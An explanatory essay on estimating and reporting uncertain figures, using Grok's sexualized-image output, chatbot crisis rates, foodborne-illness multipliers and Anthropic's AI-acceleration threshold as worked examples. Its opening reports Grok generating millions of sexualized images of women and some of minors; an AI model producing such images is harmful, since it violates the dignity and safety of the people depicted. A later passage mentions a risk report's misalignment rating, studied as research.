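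The New York Times made a separate estimate, described in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). The newspaper ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to find women and the other to find sexual content. It conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images Grok posted over nine days, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women.

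heise online's *Analyses* combines the two results into a range of 1.8 to 3 million. But that isn't a range for a single quantity, because the lower number covers only women and the higher one also covers men and children. CCDH's own figure for women was almost 2 million, about 43% of all images. The two analyses therefore agree closely on women, and most of the apparent disagreement comes from whom they counted.

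A harm rate also applies only to the period and the service that the analyst sampled. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that around the end of December about half of Grok's images on X showed people in minimal clothing, but on 13 and 14 January under 10% did. Applying CCDH's 65% to all of January would therefore greatly overstate the total. CCDH's estimate also leaves out images that people made privately in Grok's app or on its website, so it is weak evidence about Grok's total output.

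In its earlier sample, also of 20,000 images, AI Forensics manually checked the images of people who appeared to be 18 or younger and found 30 that showed young women and girls in minimal clothing. Scaling up that count the way CCDH scaled its own would give about 6,900 images, far below the lower end of the sampling interval for CCDH's estimate of 23,338. The two samples differed in definitions and dates, and a sampling interval doesn't account for either difference.

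Developers' own figures can be harder still to interpret. xAI, which makes Grok, told US Senator Chuck Grassley that by 10 January 2026 it had resubmitted more complete reports on 28,255 users to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. This figure counts reported users, so it is not directly comparable with CCDH's figure of 23,338 images. It also can't be converted into a harm rate without the total number of users over the same period. And it would rise if xAI got better at detecting offenders, even if the number of offenders stayed the same.

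### When the sample contains no cases

Some harms are so rare that a sample contains none. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives a one-sided 95% upper bound:

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

By the rule of three, finding no cases in 3,000 trials puts an upper bound of about 0.1% on the harm rate, or up to 800,000 people among 800 million users. To lower the bound to one in a million, a developer would need three million trials without a case.

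The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use and that the developer would notice every case. Running 300 prompts ten times each produces 3,000 trials, but if the model nearly always responds the same way to a given prompt, the bound is closer to 1% than to 0.1%. If the detector catches only 80% of cases, the bound for 3,000 independent trials rises from 0.1% to 0.125%.

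An estimate scaled up from a single case is also uncertain. Suppose a company with 800 million users reads the conversations of 1,000 randomly chosen users whom its classifier did not flag, and finds one in crisis. That person represents almost 800,000 others. The estimate could easily have been zero or twice as high, so the company should publish the interval with it.

Developers can find more failures by testing on difficult cases, but they can't scale those results up to all users. On OpenAI's test of more than 1,000 challenging conversations about self-harm and suicide, its new model complied with the company's standards 91% of the time. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to make its models fail, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that the error rates aren't representative of average traffic. Multiplying the 9% failure rate by 1.2 million weekly users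 therefore doesn't show that 108,000 users a week receive a bad response.

A company can combine the two approaches by reading a larger share of the conversations that look dangerous and a smaller share of the rest, then weighting each result by how common that kind of conversation is. This gives a rate for all users from far fewer readings, although any case found among the ordinary conversations still has a very large weight.

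### Foodborne illness and under-reporting multipliers

Public-health agencies have been scaling up small counts for decades. A case of food poisoning enters the official statistics only if the sick person sees a doctor and provides a sample, the laboratory runs the right test and finds the cause, and someone reports the result. If one case in 40 enters the statistics, the under-reporting multiplier is 40.

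The best-known early American estimate of foodborne illness used fixed multipliers. *Food-related illness and death in the United States* (Mead, Slutsker and colleagues, 1999) put the total at 76 million illnesses a year and attributed 62 million of them to unknown agents. In a letter published alongside *Food-Related Illness and Death in the United States Reply to Dr. Hedberg* (Mead, Slutsker and colleagues, 1999), Hedberg objected to using a multiplier based on *Salmonella* for other illnesses. He applied the multiplier to every case reported in a foodborne outbreak and got at most 7.6 million illnesses, a tenth of the published total.

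The next American estimate replaced the fixed values with distributions. Scallan, Hoekstra and colleagues (2011), in *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States*, gave most multipliers a low, a most likely and a high value, and combined them by simulation. They estimated that 31 known pathogens caused 9.4 million illnesses a year, with a 90% credible interval from 6.6 to 12.7 million. They acknowledged that other researchers could reasonably have chosen different distributions and obtained different results. *Estimating Foodborne Gastroenteritis, Australia* had also used distributions to represent sampling error and missing data.

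The new American total, including unknown agents, was 47.8 million, down from 76 million. Morris (2011), in *How Safe Is Our Food?*, explains that the drop doesn't show that food had become safer. The earlier estimate was based on an assumed 0.79 episodes of stomach illness per person per year, and the later one on 0.60, an average of three surveys. Using only the most recent survey, which found 0.73, would have brought the total much closer to the old one. Scallan and colleagues also attributed 26% of norovirus infections to food, down from 40%. The two changed assumptions alone would halve the estimated rate of foodborne norovirus illness per person, even if nobody's health had changed.

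Scallan Walter, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States*, updated the estimates for the main pathogens. For *Campylobacter*, a common cause of diarrhoea, they started from 72,218 laboratory-confirmed cases a year and a multiplier of 52.8 for undiagnosed illness. They estimated that 19% of infections came from foreign travel and that food caused 57% of the rest:

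72,218 × 52.8 × 0.81 × 0.57 ≈ 1.76 million

The published mean comes from a simulation and is slightly higher, at 1.87 million, with an interval from 0.7 to 3.76 million. The 2011 multiplier was only 30.3, and the estimate then was 845,000. Much of the increase therefore reflects better tests and a new way of calculating the multiplier.

Scallan Walter and colleagues estimated that the pathogen *Clostridium perfringens* causes 889,000 illnesses a year, over a thousand for each reported case. They had only 811 reported cases a year, all from outbreaks, which they multiplied by 28.9 to account for unreported outbreak cases and by 38.1 to account for undiagnosed illness. They borrowed the second multiplier from *Salmonella*, a shortcut Hedberg had complained about in 1999. The interval runs from 19,300 to 3.09 million, a factor of 160, which shows readers that they should not rely on the central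 estimate.

Better data can also widen an interval. The norovirus estimate was about 5.5 million in both 2011 and 2025, but its interval grew from 3.2–8.3 million to 2.2–10.3 million. The later interval reflects experts' disagreement about how much norovirus comes from food. An AI company that replaces a guessed multiplier with several experts' estimates should expect its interval to widen too.

Published intervals still leave out some sources of uncertainty. Scallan Walter and colleagues list several in the 2025 study that they couldn't quantify, such as whether people accurately remember being ill, and about 10% of the study's inputs came from judgement instead of data. An appendix to *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States* gives the source, distribution and values of each input, so a reader who doubts one can see what to change.

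AI companies would need to add a correction for false positives to this method. Scallan Walter and colleagues corrected only for missed infections, because their tests covered people who were already ill enough to see a doctor. In that group, a pathogen that the laboratory finds is probably the cause. When a classifier scans every chatbot user, most of those people aren't in crisis, so correcting only for missed cases can make the estimate much worse.

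Morris, like Scallan and colleagues, recommends measuring trends with the laboratory-confirmed cases from a consistent surveillance programme, not the scaled-up totals. OpenAI similarly warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with its past ones. When a company replaces its classifier, it can run the old and new versions on the same conversations for a few weeks. The difference between their results shows how much of any later change comes from the new classifier.

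## Writing the figure down: formats and reporting conventions

Public-health agencies usually publish a central estimate of foodborne illness with an interval around it. An AI company could report a harm rate the same way, or it could publish a range alone, a bound, a table of scenarios, a probability or a sentence without numbers. The same analysis can leave readers with quite different impressions depending on the format. The full chatbot estimate, with a median of 190,000 people in crisis and a 90% range of 29,000 to 1.25 million, is a useful test case.

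### Choosing a format

A point estimate with a range suits most purposes. Someone who has to plan for a single number can use the point, and other readers can see from the range how far off it may be. The author should say whether the point is the median or the mean, which for the chatbot is 370,000. The weakness of this format is that people can quote the point and leave out the range.

Printing the range alone prevents that, but readers who need one number then have to make one up. They might take the midpoint of 29,000 and 1.25 million, which is 640,000. That is over three times the median, and the true number has about an 85% chance of being lower. A range alone makes more sense when the author has no defensible middle value, for example when one end comes from a method biased low and the other from a method biased high.

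A lower or upper bound suits evidence that is informative in only one direction, such as a test that a model has nearly saturated or a sample that contains no cases. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a benchmark that compares models' reasoning with people's, puts GPT-5 at the 98th percentile of human performance as a best estimate, and at the 86th percentile or higher with 95% confidence. Without the confidence level, "at least the 86th percentile" would sound certain. The bound accounts for the small number of questions (37), the sample of people and the variation between runs, but it applies only to questions like those in the benchmark.

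When one assumed multiplier dominates an estimate, a scenario table lets readers choose its value. For the chatbot, that multiplier is the number of crisis conversations per person in crisis.

| Crisis conversations per person | People in crisis | 90% range from the other factors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 860,000 | 270,000 to 2.7 million |
| 4.5 | 190,000 | 60,000 to 610,000 |
| 20 | 43,000 | 13,000 to 140,000 |

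Someone who has worked with the company's logs may know which row is closest to the truth. Other readers can't tell how plausible each row is unless the author says so, and an author can shift their impression by choosing which rows to include.

The probability of exceeding a level is the most direct format for a reader who already has a level in mind. If the chatbot estimate is lognormal, there is a 71% chance that more than 100,000 people are in crisis, a 20% chance of more than 500,000 and a 7% chance of more than a million. The last probability is the most sensitive to the assumptions. It rises to 28% if the classifier might catch as few as one case in fifty, instead of one in ten. An author who publishes such a probability should also show how it changes under other reasonable assumptions.

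Words alone are appropriate when the evidence supports a direction but not a size. After its second developer trial, METR wrote that developers were probably getting a larger speed-up than a year earlier, but that its data was "only very weak evidence for the size of this increase". In a 2010 guidance note, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) advised authors who know only the sign of a change to give the sign and explain why they can't go further. It advised those who know the order of magnitude to give that, and those who have a range to attach a probability to it if they can. Words for size, such as "substantial", are riskier because readers take them to mean different numbers.

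### Rules for ranges of tenfold or more

Every range needs a stated confidence level, because AI researchers don't share a convention. Cotra's January forecast gave the middle 60% of her distribution, METR publishes 95% intervals, and the error bars in SaferAI's cyberattack models show the middle 50%. For the chatbot, the 95% range is 20,000 to 1.8 million, the 90% range is 29,000 to 1.25 million, and the 50% range is 88,000 to 410,000. All three describe the same distribution, but the top is about 90 times the bottom in the 95% range and less than 5 times the bottom in the 50% range.

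Metrologists usually give an uncertainty to at most two significant digits. For a range this wide, one digit for the middle value and one or two for the ends are enough, so the chatbot result becomes "about 200,000 people (90% range: 30,000 to 1.3 million)". The analyst should round only after multiplying. Rounding the classifier's hit rate from 0.28 to 0.3 and the conversations per person from 4.5 to 5 would lower the result from 190,000 to 160,000. Rounding outward is safer if a reader might treat the end of a range as a limit. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), a money-laundering test for language models, does this with its highest endpoints.

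A chart of such a range needs a logarithmic axis, on which equal steps multiply the value by the same factor. On an ordinary axis, the lower half of the chatbot distribution, from the bottom of the range to the median, would take up only 13% of the range's length. A log axis gives the two halves equal length but makes a 43-fold range look modest, so the author should write "log scale" in the axis title, label the steps with ordinary numbers (10,000, 100,000, 1 million) and print the values at the ends of the range beside the line. Dots are better than bars because a log axis has no zero, so a bar's length would depend on where the axis starts.

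The axis also has to be long enough to show the whole interval. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that METR's chart cuts off the top of a long interval, which makes the estimate look more precise than it is. If there is no room, an arrow labeled with the missing upper bound would solve the problem.

Authors should also show the statistical interval and the total range separately and say what each covers. For the chatbot, sampling error alone gives 150,000 to 250,000, and the assumed and borrowed multipliers widen this to 30,000 to 1.3 million. Readers who see only the statistical interval will overrate the estimate, while those who see only the total range may think a larger sample would help. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) reprints a checklist for research papers that includes an instruction to state which sources of variability an error bar captures. The checklist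 also includes a warning against symmetrical bars for lopsided quantities, because the lower end can be an impossible value, such as a negative error rate.

An author who leaves something out of an interval can at least say which way the omission biases it. Moss warns in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that all the intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats the human task times as known. Similarly, a report on the chatbot should name the number of crisis conversations per person as its largest source of uncertainty.

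The range should appear wherever the estimate does. In January 2026 one of METR's researchers insisted that when METR prints an interval next to a time horizon, "we mean those error bars". But The Decoder had already run a headline that gave the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 as "nearly five hours" and left out its wide interval. Authors can't control headlines, but they can write a title or summary sentence that includes the range and is short enough to copy, such as "Between 30,000 and 1.3 million users show signs of crisis each week". They can also put the range in the same table cell as the estimate, or print it inside the chart, so that a screenshot includes both.

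### Rewriting a bad sentence

Suppose a draft of the company's report reads:

> Our data show that 190,476 users suffer a mental-health crisis every week.

The data show only flagged conversations, the six digits are spurious, and a single week can't support "every week". The first step is to define the quantity, round it and call it an estimate:

> We estimate that in the first week of June about 200,000 people sent the chatbot a message that a psychiatrist would label as a sign of crisis.

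The second step adds the range and its confidence level:

> We estimate that in the first week of June about 200,000 people (90% range: 30,000 to 1.3 million) sent the chatbot a message that a psychiatrist would label as a sign of crisis.

The third step adds a sentence on where the range comes from:

> Most of this uncertainty comes from our assumption that each person in crisis has between 1 and 20 such conversations a week; sampling error alone would give a range of 150,000 to 250,000.

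The result is much longer than the original. If there is room for only one sentence, the version from the second step is the one to keep, because readers can ask where a range came from only if the sentence includes it.

### Conventions in other fields

Climate scientists, intelligence analysts and food-safety assessors all use fixed vocabularies for probability. The IPCC set out its scale in a 2010 guidance note, the US intelligence community in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203, 2015), and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) in its 2018 guidance on uncertainty analysis.

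| Term | IPCC | ICD 203 | EFSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% | 90–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% | 66–90% |
| About as likely as not, or roughly even | 33–66% | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% | 10–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% | 5–10% |

An event with a 60% chance is "likely" under ICD 203, the American intelligence standard, but "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's scale for climate science. Anyone who borrows these terms should print the percentages next to them. The scales are also too coarse for rare catastrophes. The lowest category is 0–1% for both the IPCC and EFSA, and 1–5% in ICD 203. In the forecasting survey on laboratory trials, a hypothetical result raised the median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak from 0.3% to 0.7%. The estimate more than doubled, but both values are "exceptionally unlikely" on the IPCC's scale.

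The IPCC uses a second scale for confidence, from very low to very high, based on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. Confidence here isn't a probability. The scale lets authors distinguish "a 10% chance, according to many consistent studies" from "a 10% chance, according to one survey". Authors can omit the confidence level from a finding that already has a probability only if their confidence is high or very high, which would be true of few estimates that rest on assumed multipliers.

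ICD 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. Its rules on assumptions are even more useful for AI estimates. Analysts must distinguish their assumptions from the underlying information, state any assumption their argument depends on, and explain what would follow if it were wrong. Where appropriate, they must also name signs that would change their judgement. Under these rules, a company estimating the speed-up of AI research would publish the exponent that converts uplift into progress, the result with other exponents, and the observation that would make it revise its estimate.

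EFSA wants assessors to express the combined effect of as many uncertainties as possible in numbers, using expert judgement where data are missing. Assessors must separately list the remaining uncertainties, which nobody can quantify, and the published probability depends on the assumptions they made about them. This is similar to reporting a total range with a note on what it leaves out.

Metrologists follow the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM). A laboratory defines the quantity, lists each component of uncertainty with the method of evaluation, and combines the components into a standard uncertainty *u*. It then usually reports an expanded uncertainty

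*U* = *k* × *u*

and states the coverage factor *k*. For a normal distribution, *k* = 2 covers about 95%. GUM's standard formula for combining components works best when they are small, but analysts can apply it to large multipliers on the log scale. For the chatbot, *u* is 1.15 and *k* is 1.645 for a 90% range, so *U* is 1.89, which corresponds to a factor of 6.6 either way. GUM also recommends realistic uncertainties over deliberately "safe" ones. If every analyst in a chain adds a private margin, the final user can't tell how much caution the result contains.

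### Standards for AI

Existing AI standards mostly cover the measured part of an estimate. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmarks, which NIST opened for comment in January 2026. One of the draft's three parts covers analysing and reporting results. According to ExecutiveGov, it recommends giving confidence intervals or standard errors and qualifying claims suitably.

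NIST's report on statistical models, published a month later, explains why an interval alone isn't enough. Evaluators commonly divide the standard deviation of a model's scores by the square root of the number of questions. NIST found that intervals calculated this way are valid for performance on similar questions but needlessly wide for performance on the exact questions in the test. Whether an interval is too wide therefore depends on which of these "accuracy" refers to. NIST wants evaluators to define the quantity they are estimating, choose an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions. NIST's own methods are still incomplete, since the report on its ARIA pilot evaluation lists "capturing and propagating measurement uncertainty" as work in progress.

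Government institutes from nine countries and the European Union published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July 2026 through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The guidance recommends reporting standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals. It does not cover human uplift studies or the interpretation of results, where most assumed multipliers enter.

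STREAM is a reporting standard for the documents that developers publish with new models. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts in writing the first version, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which covers chemical and biological benchmarks. To earn the minimum score on uncertainty, a report must give a measure such as a standard error, or a confidence interval with its confidence level. Full credit also requires the number of runs, and the uncertainty must appear in text, in a table or on a clearly labelled graph. STREAM applies the same principle to human baselines, because a comparison between a model and experts is no more certain than the less certain of the two scores.

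McCaslin and colleagues' model sentence gives a score of 47.3% with a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%, based on ten runs. Another of their examples gives a standard deviation of 8.2 points for the same score. Ten runs with that spread would produce an interval of about this width from run-to-run variation alone, so the interval probably leaves out uncertainty from the choice of questions. A developer can therefore meet STREAM's criterion with an interval that covers only one source of error. Two other criteria cover what evidence would falsify the report's conclusions and whether anyone notably disagreed with the interpretation. McCaslin and colleagues emphasise that STREAM assesses how well a developer reports an evaluation, not how good the evaluation is.

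The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, is the only one of these documents that deals directly with estimates of harm. Under Measure 3.4 of its safety and security chapter, signatory developers estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk. They can express the result as a risk score, a risk matrix or a probability distribution, or in another adequate format. The examples range from a single word, such as "moderate", to a matrix with a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros, so a developer could satisfy the measure without publishing a number. The code is stricter about the tests behind the estimate. According to the International Network, it requires them to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

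### How often evaluators report uncertainty

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers from leading conferences that introduced benchmarks for language models between 2018 and 2024. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. When two reviewers independently coded the same 46 papers, their agreement across all questions was moderate (a chance-corrected score of 0.52 out of 1), so "about one in six" is a better summary than "16.0%".

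Developers' safety reports aren't consistent either. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three used a version of the same virology test. Only the Gemini report gave labelled confidence intervals for it, but that report left out the human scores that the other two included. None of the three specified concrete conditions that would falsify its conclusions. Reed and colleagues chose these reports partly because they were unusually detailed, so others at the time were probably worse.

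The virology test also shows a limit of confidence intervals. OpenAI used an easier version in which the model picks a single answer, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. On the harder version that the test's designers recommend, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Readers could not have learned from an interval around 59% that changing the answer format would separate the two models.

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) compiled about 102,000 published results on 635 benchmarks. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results, so readers have no independent result to compare. Several organisations had reported the same measure in 181 groups of results, and scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of them. Some of those gaps may be due to chance, because the threshold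 ignores sampling error. None of these three studies counted how often authors publish a total range.

Even careful evaluators can report intervals ambiguously. In METR's *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), an AI agent attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source projects, and its code passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of runs, "±19%". The margin is 19 percentage points, which gives a range of 19% to 57%, but a reader could take it as 19% *of* 38%, which gives 31% to 45%. METR then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand and judged that none was ready to merge into the project.

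METR first published these results as a bar chart. On 13 August 2025 it replaced the chart with a flow diagram that shows more of the evidence, and noted that the original had incorrectly shown a confidence interval of [0, 0]. That interval was presumably for the share of submissions that were ready to merge. With no successes in 15 attempts, the textbook formula gives an interval of zero width, but a credible interval with a flat prior runs from about 0.2% to 21%.

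The agent passed the automated tests on four of the same 15 submissions, or 27%, give or take 20 points. The two correct intervals overlap, but the faulty chart showed one of the rates as if it were known exactly. This error doesn't affect METR's main conclusion, because METR estimated that all four passing submissions still needed at least 15 minutes of work. *AMLworld-Compact* avoids the mistake by using intervals that keep a positive width even when the observed predictions don't vary, and it states that they exclude uncertainty about future runs.

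### False certainty and useless ranges

The economist Charles Manski argues that policy analysts often express "incredible certitude", meaning exact predictions based on assumptions that nobody has good reason to believe. One of his examples is the American health-care reform of 2010. The Congressional Budget Office predicted that the law would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years, while Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the office, predicted that it would increase them by $562 billion. Neither forecast came with a range, although the two were $700 billion apart.

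Manski attributes such forecasts partly to demand. He likes to quote a story in which an economist offered President Lyndon Johnson a range and Johnson replied, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." Analysts can always produce the number by making stronger assumptions, but stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible, which Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility. Decision-makers who trust a single prediction see no reason to hedge against its being wrong or to pay for better evidence.

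Manski's remedy is to start with weak assumptions, publish the wide range they imply, and then show how each additional assumption narrows it. His bounds usually have no probabilities attached, but the same idea works with the 90% ranges for the chatbot.

| What the reader accepts as exact | 90% range for people in crisis |
|---|---|
| Only the count of conversations | 30,000 to 1.3 million |
| Also 4.5 crisis conversations per person | 60,000 to 610,000 |
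| Also that the classifier catches 28% of cases | 120,000 to 310,000 |
| Also that 60% of flags are right | 150,000 to 250,000 |

Readers can stop at the last row they believe. The statistical interval, in the bottom row, requires the most assumptions of the four, although it looks the most objective.

Wide ranges may give no guidance. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that METR's intervals are too wide to separate models that obviously differ. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) is clearly more capable than GPT-4 (March 2023), yet their intervals overlap substantially. An author who always gives enormous ranges will rarely be wrong, but a range that fits every view of recent progress can't settle a disagreement about it.

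Two models can be distinguishable even if their intervals overlap, because both took many of the same tasks, so their estimates share some errors. Suppose each model's horizon is uncertain by a factor of 2 either way. The ratio of the horizons is uncertain by a factor of 2.7 if the errors are independent, but only about 1.55 if they have a correlation of 0.8. With that correlation, a model with twice the other's horizon would be clearly distinguishable. An evaluator who wants to compare two models should therefore publish an interval for the ratio as well as one for each model.

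Sometimes the range is too wide for the decision at hand. Replacing it with a point estimate doesn't help, because the choice then depends on an assumption the reader can't see. Manski has the better argument for publishing the range, but his critics could fairly ask that reports also explain how to narrow it. METR narrowed its intervals by adding long tasks to its suite, and the chatbot company could tell readers that searching its logs for repeat users might cut its range from 43-fold to about tenfold.

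## Comparing an uncertain estimate with a safety threshold

Anthropic's policy calls for stronger security and closer monitoring by the time its research runs at twice the old pace. In August 2026, the company had to decide whether that had happened. Rodriguez quotes the answer in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers.

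Both statements can be true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but the two numbers differ by only 1.5%, and nobody can measure the pace of research that precisely. A reader who sees "less than a factor of 2" might imagine 1.3 or 1.5 and is unlikely to guess 1.97. In its review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had by 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL quotes METR's opinion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

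### METR's November assessment

METR studied Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October and published its assessment on 5 November. According to thezvi, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and internal surveys, and conducted about 15 interviews. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's capability index, a combined benchmark score. METR found that it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had published a ratio of 1.7 with its model Haiku 5.5, and Infobae explains that METR's is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. When METR repeated the calculation with other benchmarks, models and statistical methods, the results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, though most were close to 2.

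| Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 1.97 | METR's calculation from Anthropic's private numbers, set against the August statement |
| 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | Growth of the capability index since October 2025 ÷ growth before |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | The same ratio under other analysis choices |
| About 2 (1.3 or 3 would be unsurprising) | METR's judgement from all the evidence, for well-specified tasks |
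| About 80% | METR's estimate of the share of the acceleration that AI caused |
| About 12x | Staff's own estimates of their productivity with the newest internal model |

The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that the staff's poll answers were double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Under Greenblatt's formula, 12x would mean progress about 2.9 times as fast. That is near the top of METR's range, but METR gave the polls very little weight.

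The philosopher Toby Ord made the best-known objection to the index result. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Ord gets a ratio of about 1.4 after allowing for that jump. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the test scores were only the part of METR's reasoning that Anthropic left unredacted, not the main reason for its conclusion. Rodriguez adds that Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when measured against other companies' models. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up or may have tuned its models to the tests less than its rivals did.

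METR says its estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. But the acceleration could increase as AI takes over more research tasks. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team, although the group settled on a doubling.

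### Four fifths of a doubling

A threshold of "twice as fast" needs a baseline, and published accounts of Anthropic's threshold suggest more than one. SiliconANGLE quotes it as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates", which uses a past pace as the baseline. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) describes the August verdict as a belief that research was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI, so the baseline is a hypothetical pace for the same period.

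The two comparisons give the same answer only if AI caused the whole acceleration. METR attributes about 80% of it to AI. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, AI added 0.8 and other causes 0.2. The old pace plus AI's contribution is 1.8. Without AI, today's pace would be 1.2, so AI makes research 2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.67 times as fast.

| What has to double | Value now | Total speed-up needed to reach 2x | Chance that the total is that high |
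|---|---|---|---|
| Today's pace ÷ the old pace, whatever the cause | 2.0x | 2.0x | 50% |
| The old pace plus AI's contribution ÷ the old pace | 1.8x | 2.25x | 32% |
| Today's pace ÷ today's pace without AI | 1.67x | 2.67x | 12% |

The last column is based on a lognormal distribution with a median of 2 and METR's "1.3x or 3x" as the 90% range. The 80% share is held fixed. METR didn't give a confidence level for those two multipliers. If they mark an 80% range instead, the last two chances rise to 36% and 18%.

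The words SiliconANGLE quotes and Rodriguez's paraphrase, "two years of progress in one", both fit the top row best. Cotra, who works at METR, read both the assessment and Anthropic's policy, and thought the company had already crossed its threshold. Even in the top row, the size of the speedup depends on which baseline is used, because METR's runs from March 2024 to October 2025, when AI was already helping a little. If AI had sped up research by 10% in those years, a doubling since then would be a 2.2-fold increase over the pre-AI pace.

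Anthropic had also revised this threshold since its previous risk report, and the August report has a section on the change. Revising a threshold is reasonable when the old wording was vague. But a developer that revises a threshold while its estimate is close to it should publish the result under both versions, so that readers can tell whether the pace changed or only the definition.

### When the evidence is redacted

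METR submitted a report of about 100 pages for Anthropic to redact. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It freely stated its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a longer explanation from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's responsible scaling officer. He argued that the details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could help others go faster and worsen the risks that worry METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He thought the company had made the right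 decision but was still weighing it.

That argument is plausible, and it is also convenient for the company. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. It also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. So the full version might not have settled the question either.

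The redactions matter more for some figures than for others. A reader who trusts only the public index, at 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, would put the chance of a total above 2x at roughly 40%, only slightly below the 50% or so that METR estimates with the redacted evidence included. The 80% share is harder to assess because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it, and the lower two rows of the table above depend on it. If the share were 60%, research would be only 1.43 times as fast as without AI, and an outsider has little basis for choosing between 60% and 80%.

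Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the whole text of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it redacted nothing. The reviewers had seen only the internal version of the risk report, so they had fewer secrets to reveal than reviewers with deeper access would. Reviewers with that access learn more but can probably publish a smaller share of what they learn.

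The subject of that review also shows why a numerical threshold is useful. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Outsiders can dispute the word "low", but they can't calculate a figure such as 1.97 and compare it with that rating.

### Anthropic's second answer

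In November, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace within weeks, including where the company stands against its policy. The first answer appeared in the paperwork for its stock-market listing. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic says in its latest filing that it has now crossed the threshold, based on the current pace and what it expects from its next models. It adds that it is evaluating the implications, but does not specify what it will do.

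The verdict went from "not crossed" to "crossed" in about three months, while METR's figures went from 1.97 to about 2. Anthropic had learned more by then and expected more from its coming models, so the reversal may be justified. But readers learn very little from a yes-or-no verdict on the day it appears if it depends on such a small difference. "About as likely as not" would have been a better description in August and still a defensible one in November.

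### Choosing a decision rule

A company whose range includes its threshold still has to decide whether to act or wait. The simplest rule is to act when the central estimate reaches the threshold. Under this rule, Anthropic could wait at 1.97 but had to act at 2. The result doesn't depend on the width of the range, so it is the same for 1.97 with a range of 1.9 to 2.05 as for 1.97 with a range of 1 to 4.

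A more cautious rule is to act when the upper end of the range reaches the threshold. The upper end was 2.8 or 3, well past the threshold of 2, so Anthropic would have had to act in August or earlier. This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to wait. It also gives developers a reason to measure better, since a narrower range allows a higher central estimate before the rule applies. But it gives them a reason to publish only the statistical interval too, so the policy has to specify a total range.

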